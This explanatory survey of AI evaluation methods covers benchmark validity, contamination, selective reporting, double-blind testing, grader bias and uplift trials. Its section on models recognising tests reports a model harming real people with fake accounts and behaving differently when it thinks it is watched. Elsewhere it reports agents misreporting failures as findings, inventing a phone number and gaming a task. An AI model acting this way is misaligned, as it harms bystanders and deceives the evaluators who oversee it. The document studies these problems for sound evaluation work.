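Psychologists check a test by looking at what it correlates with. Convergent validity means that tests of the same construct agree, so a language model that does well on MATH should also do well on FrontierMath. Discriminant validity means that tests of different constructs agree less. If MATH scores predicted results on a history quiz as well as they predicted results on FrontierMath, there would be little reason to think MATH measured mathematics in particular.

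Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis by one of the reviewers above, examines both with a latent factor model. This statistical technique explains many scores by a few hidden abilities, called factors:

xᵢ = Lᵢ₁f₁ + Lᵢ₂f₂ + … + Lᵢₖfₖ + eᵢ

Here xᵢ is a language model's score on benchmark i, f₁ to fₖ are its hidden abilities, and eᵢ is an error specific to that benchmark. Each L, called a loading, is the weight of one ability in one benchmark. The analyst observes only the scores and estimates everything else from how scores on different benchmarks vary together across many language models. If f₁ is mathematical ability, MATH and FrontierMath should both have high loadings on it (convergent validity), and the history quiz should have a lower one (discriminant validity).

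Kearns applied this to 4,395 openly available language models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The tasks converged strongly, with an average correlation of 0.64, but they discriminated poorly. One factor accounted for 72 percent of the tasks' shared variance and had the highest loading on 15 of the 19. Models with more parameters (adjustable internal values) scored higher on this factor, and the number of parameters explained about 47 percent of the variation in those scores. Kearns concludes that the factor is mostly a stand-in for model size.

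The thesis proposes a "structured capabilities model" with two changes. It lets a language model's size influence each ability, and it assumes that scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve, not a straight line. Two large factors, which explain 41 and 36 percent of the shared variance, then replace the single dominant one. A third, which explains 14 percent, resembles a smaller factor from the first model. It matters most for tasks that require keeping track of several steps, and it appears mainly in the largest language models. A version with the curve but without size produced almost the same three factors, so the curve seems to account for most of the change. The structured model also predicted results on left-out tasks with a lower average error than an existing method (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant. All 19 tasks are multiple-choice questions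 in rather artificial settings, so the three factors may not exist elsewhere.

Scores on different benchmarks are highly correlated, which justifies combining them into an index like Epoch AI's but weakens any claim that a particular benchmark measures a particular skill. A high score on a "causal judgement" task, for example, is weaker evidence of causal judgement if the model does equally well on everything else.

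### Contamination

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems in which a model has to fix a fault in real software. The problems and the original fixes are public, and developers train models on the same public code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check for memorised answers. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each problem and 15 turns to elicit memorised material from three other models: a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. Gemini did so for one problem when given only the identifier.

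This proves exposure, but it doesn't show how much the exposure raised scores. For other benchmarks, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models, and another in which score inflation increased with both the amount of contamination and model size.

To keep test questions out of training data, benchmark builders can put a unique piece of text, called a canary string, in their files so that developers can find and remove them. This works only if developers look for the string and nobody reposts the questions without it. Builders can also generate fresh questions automatically or keep some questions secret. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same check for leaks found fewer and milder cases.

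### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. CAISI (2026) gives a clear example from April 2026, when it compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models. These are some of its results, in percent. The last row gives an overall rating based on a form of item response theory, in which a 200-point lead means three times the odds of solving a given task.

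| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (contest mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71 | 46 | 32 (partly estimated) |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language; withheld) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles; withheld) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
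| Overall rating | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro appear equal on contest mathematics, but their overall ratings are 460 points apart, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about twelve times DeepSeek's. The usual remedy for a saturated benchmark is a harder one, which will also saturate.

### Faulty questions

Scores can also level off because the remaining questions are flawed. The best result on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the six months before OpenAI investigated the benchmark. The company picked 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the problems.

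The most common flaw, found in 35.5 percent of the 138 problems, was an automatic test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. One test required a function named "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned, so working solutions failed. In another 18.8 percent, the test checked for features that the description did not specify.

The flawed problems make up about 16 percent of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84 percent. A much higher score would probably mean the model had prior knowledge of the problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the problems that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included a detail from the release notes of a later version of the software.

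Careful review can miss such faults. SWE-bench Verified came out of a 2024 review in which three experts checked every problem to remove them. The later audit found more, partly because it concentrated on the problems that capable models kept failing. That is an efficient way to search, but it misses faults that let wrong answers pass.

### Selective reporting

A developer can also mislead with accurate scores by choosing which ones to publish. Trask and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Singh and others reporting that one leading lab tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and then published the top scorer. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the highest score would have been about two standard errors above the true level by luck.

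Developers also choose which benchmarks to report. On those DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI committed to a set of nine benchmarks from five fields before seeing results, and it placed V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 1 point on GPQA-Diamond and 5 points on SWE-bench Verified, which are both public, but by 16 and 17 points on the two withheld benchmarks.

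Contamination may not explain the wider gap, because the withheld benchmarks are also the unsaturated ones, where differences between models have room to show. V4 Pro also trailed by 14 points on the hacking challenges, which CAISI drew from an existing platform. CAISI's comparison shows that the choice of benchmarks changed the model's position relative to its rivals by about six months, but it does not show why DeepSeek chose its benchmarks.

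Independent tests don't always contradict a developer's claims. The Chinese company Z.ai called its GLM-5.2 the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI (2026) found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model overall at its release, though level with an American model released half a year earlier.

Committing to benchmarks in advance, as CAISI did, is an easy remedy. A leaderboard can require developers to publish the results of every private variant or limit how many variants they submit.

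### Models that recognise a test

The newest threat affects tests of behaviour more than tests of skill. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model attacked real people who had nothing to do with the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

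Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. The reason could be improved training or a greater awareness of being tested, and evaluators cannot tell which from a score alone. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of the scenarios it does not recognise as tests, and never in those it does. If it recognises 40 percent of test scenarios, evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of 3 percent. If its successor has the same habits but recognises 80 percent, they will measure 1 percent and may report a large improvement in safety.

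Models seem to be recognising tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures that Anthropic published in November for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator examined transcripts of automated safety tests using tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43 percent of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

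These scores do not show how much better or worse the model would have behaved if it had not suspected a test. cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of the direction or size of this difference. Evaluators need what cheema calls evaluation invariance, meaning that the model behaves the same whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. They could measure this by running matched scenarios with and without signs of a test, although a capable model may notice signs that the evaluators missed.

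If a model often recognises tests, a low rate of misbehaviour is weak evidence about how it behaves in ordinary use until someone measures how much recognising a test changes its behaviour. Misbehaviour is still informative, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat it as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

### Withheld test data

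Secret questions are the most direct defence against contamination. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, the programme with hidden test sets that began in July 2026, relies on two kinds of volunteers. According to the road map from NIST (2026), it works as follows:

1. A data provider submits an original dataset that nobody else can access, along with a meaningful task to perform on it.
2. A model provider submits a model.
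3. NIST runs the model on the data in a closed environment.
4. The data provider learns how leading models perform on its task, and the model provider learns how its model compares with others.
5. NIST publishes the scores on a leaderboard, with the name of the model and a measure of uncertainty.

NIST plans four phases. In the first, it will accept very few new tests and models while it works out its procedures with outside partners. In the second, it will add more varied tasks and ways of evaluating them. It will increase the number of tests and models in the third phase and continue that growth in the fourth as needs change. It eventually aims to have hundreds of tests.

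The programme launched with only three tests and results from one model. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes tests of image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, gives August as the start of the evaluation period, and lists no scores. Results from one model cannot show whether secrecy changes the ranking of models. The design also requires companies to hand over their models, which companies with valuable models may be unwilling to do.

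A pilot at Google DeepMind addressed that reluctance. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe the usual dilemma: either the evaluator reveals the questions to the company, or the company gives the evaluator its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The pilot put both in a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the owner of the machine cannot read it. Trask and colleagues set out seven steps:

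1. The company prepares the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator prepares the questions and the scoring code.
2. One of them starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off and no other privilege.
3. Both ask the enclave for a signed fingerprint of its software and check that it is the software they agreed on.
4. If necessary, they exchange mock versions of the model and the test so that each can write compatible code.
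5. Both upload their code and secret material, and may black out sensitive parts of the code.
6. Each reviews the other's code. A program confirms that the blacked-out parts use only permitted functions, none of which can send data out. Both then give their approval.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whoever they agreed should receive it.

AVERI, a non-profit evaluator, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that is far from Google's best, with reserve questions from MLCommons, an industry body, that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that an earlier trial, in 2024, had no real secrets to protect because it used the old, public model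 GPT-2 and a sample of a public biology dataset. OpenMined makes the software used in both the 2024 trial and the Gemini tests, and NIST has announced a research agreement between OpenMined and CAISI.

Trask and colleagues published no scores, so the pilot is evidence only about the procedure. The procedure also fell short of the design. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of Google's code, because some of it was proprietary and too difficult to rewrite in time. Google's own services signed and verified the fingerprint, so the evaluator still had to trust Google to some degree. The pilot ran on a single specialised chip, and the largest models would need many. The computing overhead was a minor obstacle, at below 5 percent. Legal agreements and code review took more effort.

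### The measurement trap

In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco doubt that better tests will be enough. They argue that the people who measure AI face the same competitive pressures and incentives as the people who build it. Once a score matters, developers aim for it, and it stops measuring what it was meant to measure. The economist Charles Goodhart observed this in monetary policy in 1975. More recently, Volkswagen engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. Gasser and colleagues add that an AI model may learn to do this without anyone intending it. They consider withheld data necessary but call it "a first-order solution to a second-order problem", because it treats each spoiled benchmark as a separate accident.

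Gasser and colleagues overstate part of this argument when they write that models learn from an evaluation while it is under way and adapt immediately. A model's weights do not change during an ordinary benchmark run. The adaptation comes later, when developers train on the questions or use scores to choose between versions of a model. Withholding the data prevents developers from training on the questions. It can also make the scores less useful for choosing between versions if the organiser limits how often developers may submit, since a developer with unlimited attempts can learn from the scores without seeing a question.

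Other objections to benchmarks still apply when the test is secret. A model can recognise a secret question as a test as easily as a public one. Participation in NIST's programme is voluntary, so a developer who expects a poor result can decline to take part. Secrecy also makes faulty questions harder to find. OpenAI's engineers could show that SWE-bench Verified rejected correct answers because they could read the problems and the tests, whereas users of a double-blind score have to rely on the evaluator's own checks. A secret test can also have poor construct validity. PortBench measures how well models translate programs from one programming language to another, and keeping it private does not help show that this represents software engineering as a whole.

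Gasser and colleagues propose that oversight bodies continually examine their own evaluation methods. These bodies would use several metrics that constrain one another, bring in evaluators with different incentives, and give every major evaluation framework a sunset clause, so that it lapses unless shown to still work. Warning signs would include sudden saturation, shrinking differences between top models, and benchmark gains without matching gains in real use.

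Sunset clauses would have flagged SWE-bench Verified, which remained a standard measure for about a year and a half before OpenAI abandoned it. But retiring a benchmark interrupts the record of progress unless evaluators run enough models on both the old test and the new one. The reviewers would also have their own incentives, and Gasser and colleagues concede that existing institutions cannot yet do this work. Their last warning sign is the hardest for an interested party to manipulate, but it requires evidence from outside the benchmark, which few evaluators collect.

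## Judgements by experts, users and other models

Much of the work that people want from AI systems, such as a research plan, a chart or a reply to a patient, has no single correct answer, so somebody has to judge it. The judges may be experts with written criteria, members of the public who vote for the answer they prefer, or other AI models. Models are faster and cheaper than experts, so evaluators want to know how far models can replace experts.

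### Expert rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria that graders check one at a time. Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, created rubrics for 322 jobs that people had already completed to the client's satisfaction. According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 acceptance criteria per job and labelled each one critical, important, optional or pitfall. An agent's work could count as complete only if it met every critical criterion.

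The rule for combining a rubric's criteria has a large effect on the result. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria and an agent has an 80 percent chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its average score will be 80 percent. But a client who wants finished work cares how often the agent meets all ten criteria, which is only about 11 percent of the time, because 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11.

The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark of freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a rate of 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 2.5 percent for the best agent at the benchmark's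 release. The newer models also had better supporting software, which may explain part of the increase.

### Agreement between graders

Two experts can apply the same rubric and disagree. The share of answers on which they agree is easy to calculate but can flatter them. If two graders each pass 80 of 100 answers at random, they will still agree on about 68, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

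kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the graders agree on 84 answers, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Agreement between experts judging research can be close to chance. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the researchers in the other pair 53 percent of the time, while chance would give 50 percent. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the text.

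Discussion alone did not improve overall agreement, which was 49 percent afterwards. Agreement rose only where researchers said they were strongly confident, from 59 to 68 percent (a kappa of about 0.36), and those cases made up less than a fifth of the comparisons. Keeping only confident judgements gives evaluators more consistent labels, but the resulting test leaves out most of the decisions that experts find hard.

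### Epoch AI's grading of its own work

Epoch AI graded six models by hand on tasks its staff do regularly. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October 2026 round, which had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research design. Each model had its own workspace, roughly the information a new employee would get, one attempt per task and no human help.

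In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored the models' work by the share of rubric items it met, with 100 percent meaning that Epoch could safely hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65 percent. Hong and colleagues warn against reading this as 65 percent of the way to automation, partly because the models may have met the easier items. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to respond, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

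In November, Hong reported results for newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch would expect a contractor to. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the most important findings.

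The 17-point gap suggests that hand grading picks up differences that the index misses, which is plausible because most of the index comes from tasks that a program can score. But chance can easily affect the results of a test this small. With 11 tasks, scoring 60 points higher on one raises the average by more than 5 points. The rubrics also reflect one employer's standards. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, so the average reflects work that is still difficult for models and understates how much of Epoch's work they can do.

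### Votes by users

Public leaderboards use the judgements of ordinary users instead of experts. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, a user writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) lists hidden identities and varied prompts among the strengths of this design, but warns that developers may fit their models to the formats and subjects popular on the site. Votes also measure what users prefer, and users may prefer a wrong answer if they cannot check it.

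A model that has faced weak opponents will win more often, so the site cannot rank models by their share of wins. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength and assumes that

probability that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

Suppose A wins two thirds of its contests with B, and B wins three quarters of its contests with C. Strengths of 6, 3 and 1 fit these results. The formula then predicts that A would beat C in 6 of 7 contests, or 86 percent, even if the two have never been compared. Leaderboards usually convert strengths to a scale on which a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. On that scale, A is about 120 points above B and 311 above C.

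Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, list the conditions this method needs. The contests must be a fair sample, a chain of contests must connect all the models, and preferences must be transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C. They examined data on 2 million contests and 243 models and concluded that the site's practices violated some of these conditions.

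Singh and colleagues complained mainly about private testing. Meta tested 27 private variants shortly before it released Llama 4, and a further 16 on the site's leaderboard for images brought its total to 43. The site did not require developers to publish every result. To find out how much this could help a developer, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. With that gap, the higher-scoring copy would be expected to win 52 percent of contests against the other, and the difference is well within the margins of error of about 20 points either way. But a developer who publishes only the higher score still gets a better rank. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

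The size of the advantage from many variants is less certain. Singh and colleagues estimated it by simulation, but their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and only about 50 from twenty in another.

Access to the site's data was also unequal. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30 percent. When the researchers raised the share of this data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a test that closely tracks Chatbot Arena rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Gains on other tasks were limited, so the added data had mostly fitted the model to Arena voters' preferences.

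The researchers acknowledge that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The site's operators replied that every developer was welcome to submit models for testing, and that a developer who chose to run fewer tests than a rival had not been treated unfairly. This reply answers the charge of favouritism better than it answers the statistical objection, which would hold even if every developer had the same access.

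### Models as graders

Evaluators often have a model grade answers against an expert's rubric. HealthBench Professional, an OpenAI benchmark, contains 525 conversations between clinicians and ChatGPT. Physicians wrote the rubrics, and a model checks each answer against them. A long answer has more chances to satisfy a criterion, and the scoring corrects for length. According to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*, an answer loses 2.94 points for every 1,000 characters above 2,000 and gains points at the same rate below 2,000.

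Model graders have other biases. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, the probability a model gave to one of them changed by up to 25 percentage points. The usual remedy is to run both orders and average the results. Hong found that models also preferred their own output to better work by people, a bias that averaging over both orders cannot fix.

An evaluator can measure a grader's errors by asking people to grade a random sample of the same answers. This gives two rates: how often the model accepts answers that people consider good, and how often it rejects those they consider bad. Suppose it accepts 90 percent of the good answers and rejects 80 percent of the bad ones, so it wrongly accepts the other 20 percent. If it passes 50 percent of all answers and the true pass rate is p, then

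0.50 = 0.90 × p + 0.20 × (1 − p)

p = (0.50 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) ≈ 0.43

The true pass rate is about 43 percent. Among 1,000 answers, about 429 would be good and 571 bad. The grader would pass 386 of the good ones and 114 of the bad ones, or 500 in total.

The correction removes a bias but adds uncertainty, because the two rates are estimates. If people graded 100 good and 100 bad answers to measure those rates, and the model then graded 1,000 others, the 95 percent interval for the true pass rate would run from about 34 to 51 percent. Most of that width comes from the small human-graded sample, so the interval would narrow if people graded a few hundred more answers, but hardly at all if the model graded a million.

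The grader's error rates can also differ between the models under test. Suppose two models both have a true pass rate of 43 percent, but the grader wrongly accepts 20 percent of the first model's bad answers and 30 percent of the second's, perhaps because the second model's style resembles the grader's. Their uncorrected pass rates will be 50 and 56 percent, even though their true rates are equal. An evaluator comparing models therefore needs a human-graded sample from each.

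### Can models judge research?

This correction treats human grades as the truth, which is a strong assumption where experts disagree. Baig and colleagues built the TASTE benchmark from the clearest cases in their data, 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77 percent of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 percent.

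The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60 percent of the time, while others scored as low as 41 percent. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so nearly all the models' scores were indistinguishable from guessing. Fable 5's score rose from 48 percent at low effort to 60 percent at maximum effort, which let it reason for longer.

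Part of the problem was that the models focused on how well each proposal answered the question Claude Opus 4.6 had written it for, although the rubric told graders not to. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, so it must have done much worse on the other 18. On those 18, removing the question from the prompt improved the models' accuracy by 17 points.

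Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance on TASTE, although both were among the leading models on general benchmarks for agents. A score below chance, such as 41 percent, could be bad luck with so few pairs, or the model may consistently favour qualities that the researchers do not.

The human labels in *TASTE* also have limits. A commenter on the forum LessWrong calculated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. The researchers had between six months and four years of experience in the field. Nobody has carried out the proposals to see which would produce useful research, so TASTE measures agreement with experts but not whether the experts were right.

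### Open-world evaluations

Another approach is to give an agent one long, realistic task and study closely what it does. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, call this an open-world evaluation. They describe five typical features, none of them decisive:

- The agent works in a real setting, with live users, services or platforms.
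- The task would take a person days or weeks.
- There are only one or a few tasks.
- People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the skill under test.
- The evaluators rely mainly on a close reading of the agent's logs, not on an average score.

For their first test, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, and told it that this was an evaluation. They argue that whether an agent recognises a test matters less when the test measures what it can do, because an agent that succeeds has shown the ability either way.

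The agent took 45 minutes to write an app for breathing exercises, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything for review. Apple approved the app ten days later. Development and submission accounted for only $25 of the test's total cost of about $1,000. Nearly all the rest went on checking every few minutes whether Apple had replied. The agent needed one avoidable intervention, when it could not find login details it already had.

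Most worryingly, the agent invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for a real one. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the logs, and a pass-or-fail score would have shown only a success. Four weeks before publishing, they also warned Apple that spammers might soon be able to submit apps in large numbers.

Human help makes it harder to say what an agent achieved. In an experiment by Papailiopoulos and collaborators, two coding agents tried to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both failed and gamed the task when working alone, but one succeeded with human guidance. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want evaluators to document every human intervention. They also recommend stating what the test is meant to measure, rehearsing it, monitoring the agent live, releasing the logs and reporting costs.

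These evaluations are poor at comparing models. When each agent gets only one or a few runs, luck can outweigh any real difference between them. One success in one attempt is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a success rate as low as 5 percent. Apple may also revise its review process, and a later agent may find a published account of the test online, so a repeat a year later would not be the same test. Kapoor and colleagues accept these limitations because they want early warning of what agents can do under good conditions. Where the budget allows, they suggest repeating the task and reporting the success rate for a given amount of money, which would also give a buyer some idea of what to expect from an ordinary attempt.

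## Controlled experiments with people

Experts grading an AI system's answer can judge whether it is good, but not whether the user will understand it and use it well. A chatbot user has to describe the problem, get a correct answer and apply it. Suppose users describe their problem adequately 70 percent of the time, the model then answers correctly 90 percent of the time, and users apply a correct answer properly 80 percent of the time. If a failure at any step spoils the result, users will succeed only about half the time (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.50), although the model would score 90 percent on a benchmark of well-written questions. Users can also do better than the model's benchmark score, because they sometimes catch its mistakes.

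In a trial of medical advice by researchers at the University of Oxford, members of the public used language models to work out what might be wrong with a fictional patient and where to seek care. Participants did much worse than the same models did alone, and no better than a control group.

Only comparison with the control group could show that the models had not helped. Studies of uplift therefore need a baseline, which NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, calls a "status quo". Despite its name, uplift can be zero or negative.

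### How a randomised trial works

A randomised trial can test whether an AI tutoring system improves pupils' mathematics. A computer assigns each pupil by chance to the tutoring system or to a control group, so the groups are alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. If pupils chose for themselves, those who used the system might be keener or further ahead to begin with, which would bias the comparison.

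The authority also has to decide what help the control group gets. If those pupils have a textbook and a search engine, the trial compares AI with those tools rather than with no help. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts with experience of uplift studies, one of whom pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI assistants. Keeping a control group away from AI is also becoming harder, since ordinary software increasingly includes it.

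The outcome might be a score on a mathematics test at the end of term. If pupils can use the tutoring system during the test, the score measures assisted performance. If they can't, it measures what they have learned, and the two may differ a lot. Markers should not know which group a pupil was in. Pupils will know their own group, so their expectations of AI may affect how they work.

In the main analysis, the authority should compare the groups as the computer assigned them, including pupils who rarely logged in. Excluding those pupils would mean comparing the keener part of one group with the whole of the other. Suppose the average score is 64.5 with the tutoring system and 60 without it, and scores in each group have a standard deviation of 15. The effect size, often written d, is the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation, 4.5/15 = 0.3. This lets researchers compare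 effects across tests with different scales, though how much an effect of 0.3 matters to a school may depend heavily on how hard the test is.

### How many people a trial needs

With n people in each group and a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the difference is σ√(2/n). As with benchmark questions, the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Solving for n gives

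n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

For d = 0.3 this is 2 × 7.84 / 0.09 ≈ 174.2, so the authority needs 175 pupils per group, or 350 in all. With that many pupils, the 95 percent interval for the 4.5-point difference would run from about 1.4 to 7.6 points. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many pupils.

Pupils may also pass on what they learn from the tutoring system to classmates in the control group, which would hide part of its effect. The authority can reduce this by assigning whole classes. But classmates tend to have similar results, much like marks on related benchmark questions, so the number needed grows by a factor of

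1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of pupils per class and ρ the correlation between classmates' results. With 25 pupils per class and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 3.4, and the authority needs about 600 pupils per group.

Many uplift studies are far smaller. Among the 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts, the median had 110 participants. With two groups of 55, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.53 standard deviations and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one, so it can easily miss an effect that would matter.

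### Software developers

A trial can also randomise tasks instead of people. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), the research non-profit METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Because every developer worked under both conditions, differences in skill affected the comparison much less, so a small group could produce an informative result.

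The developers took 19 percent longer with AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had saved them 20 percent. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a saving of 39 percent and machine learning researchers 38 percent.

METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers". That seems right, because the developers were experts in code they knew well and mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations old. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) cites a controlled experiment by Peng and others in which programmers with GitHub Copilot finished tasks substantially faster, and field studies by Cui and others in which the gains depended strongly on context. Errors in estimating speedup matter beyond METR's study because many claims about AI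 and productivity rest on people's own estimates of the time they save. In a later survey of its own, METR (2026) calls surveys a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these estimates, where a minus sign means that developers took less time with AI:

| Trial and group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
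|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, but the selection of developers and tasks is a more serious problem than the intervals' width. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some off. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

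Developers' choices about which tasks to submit can hide even a large effect. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each without AI and two hours each with it. AI would cut the total from 80 hours to 44, a saving of 45 percent. If the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the trial will show no saving. Randomisation cannot correct this, because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit.

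One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the condition without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped these developers up, and by more than it estimated, but considers the data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

A trial of AI tools could give all developers the same tasks. They could then not choose their own, but the tasks would be less like their usual work. The trial could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to join, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect.

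### Novices in a laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. This raised concerns about biological weapons, but a model that can answer such questions does not necessarily make a novice competent in a laboratory.

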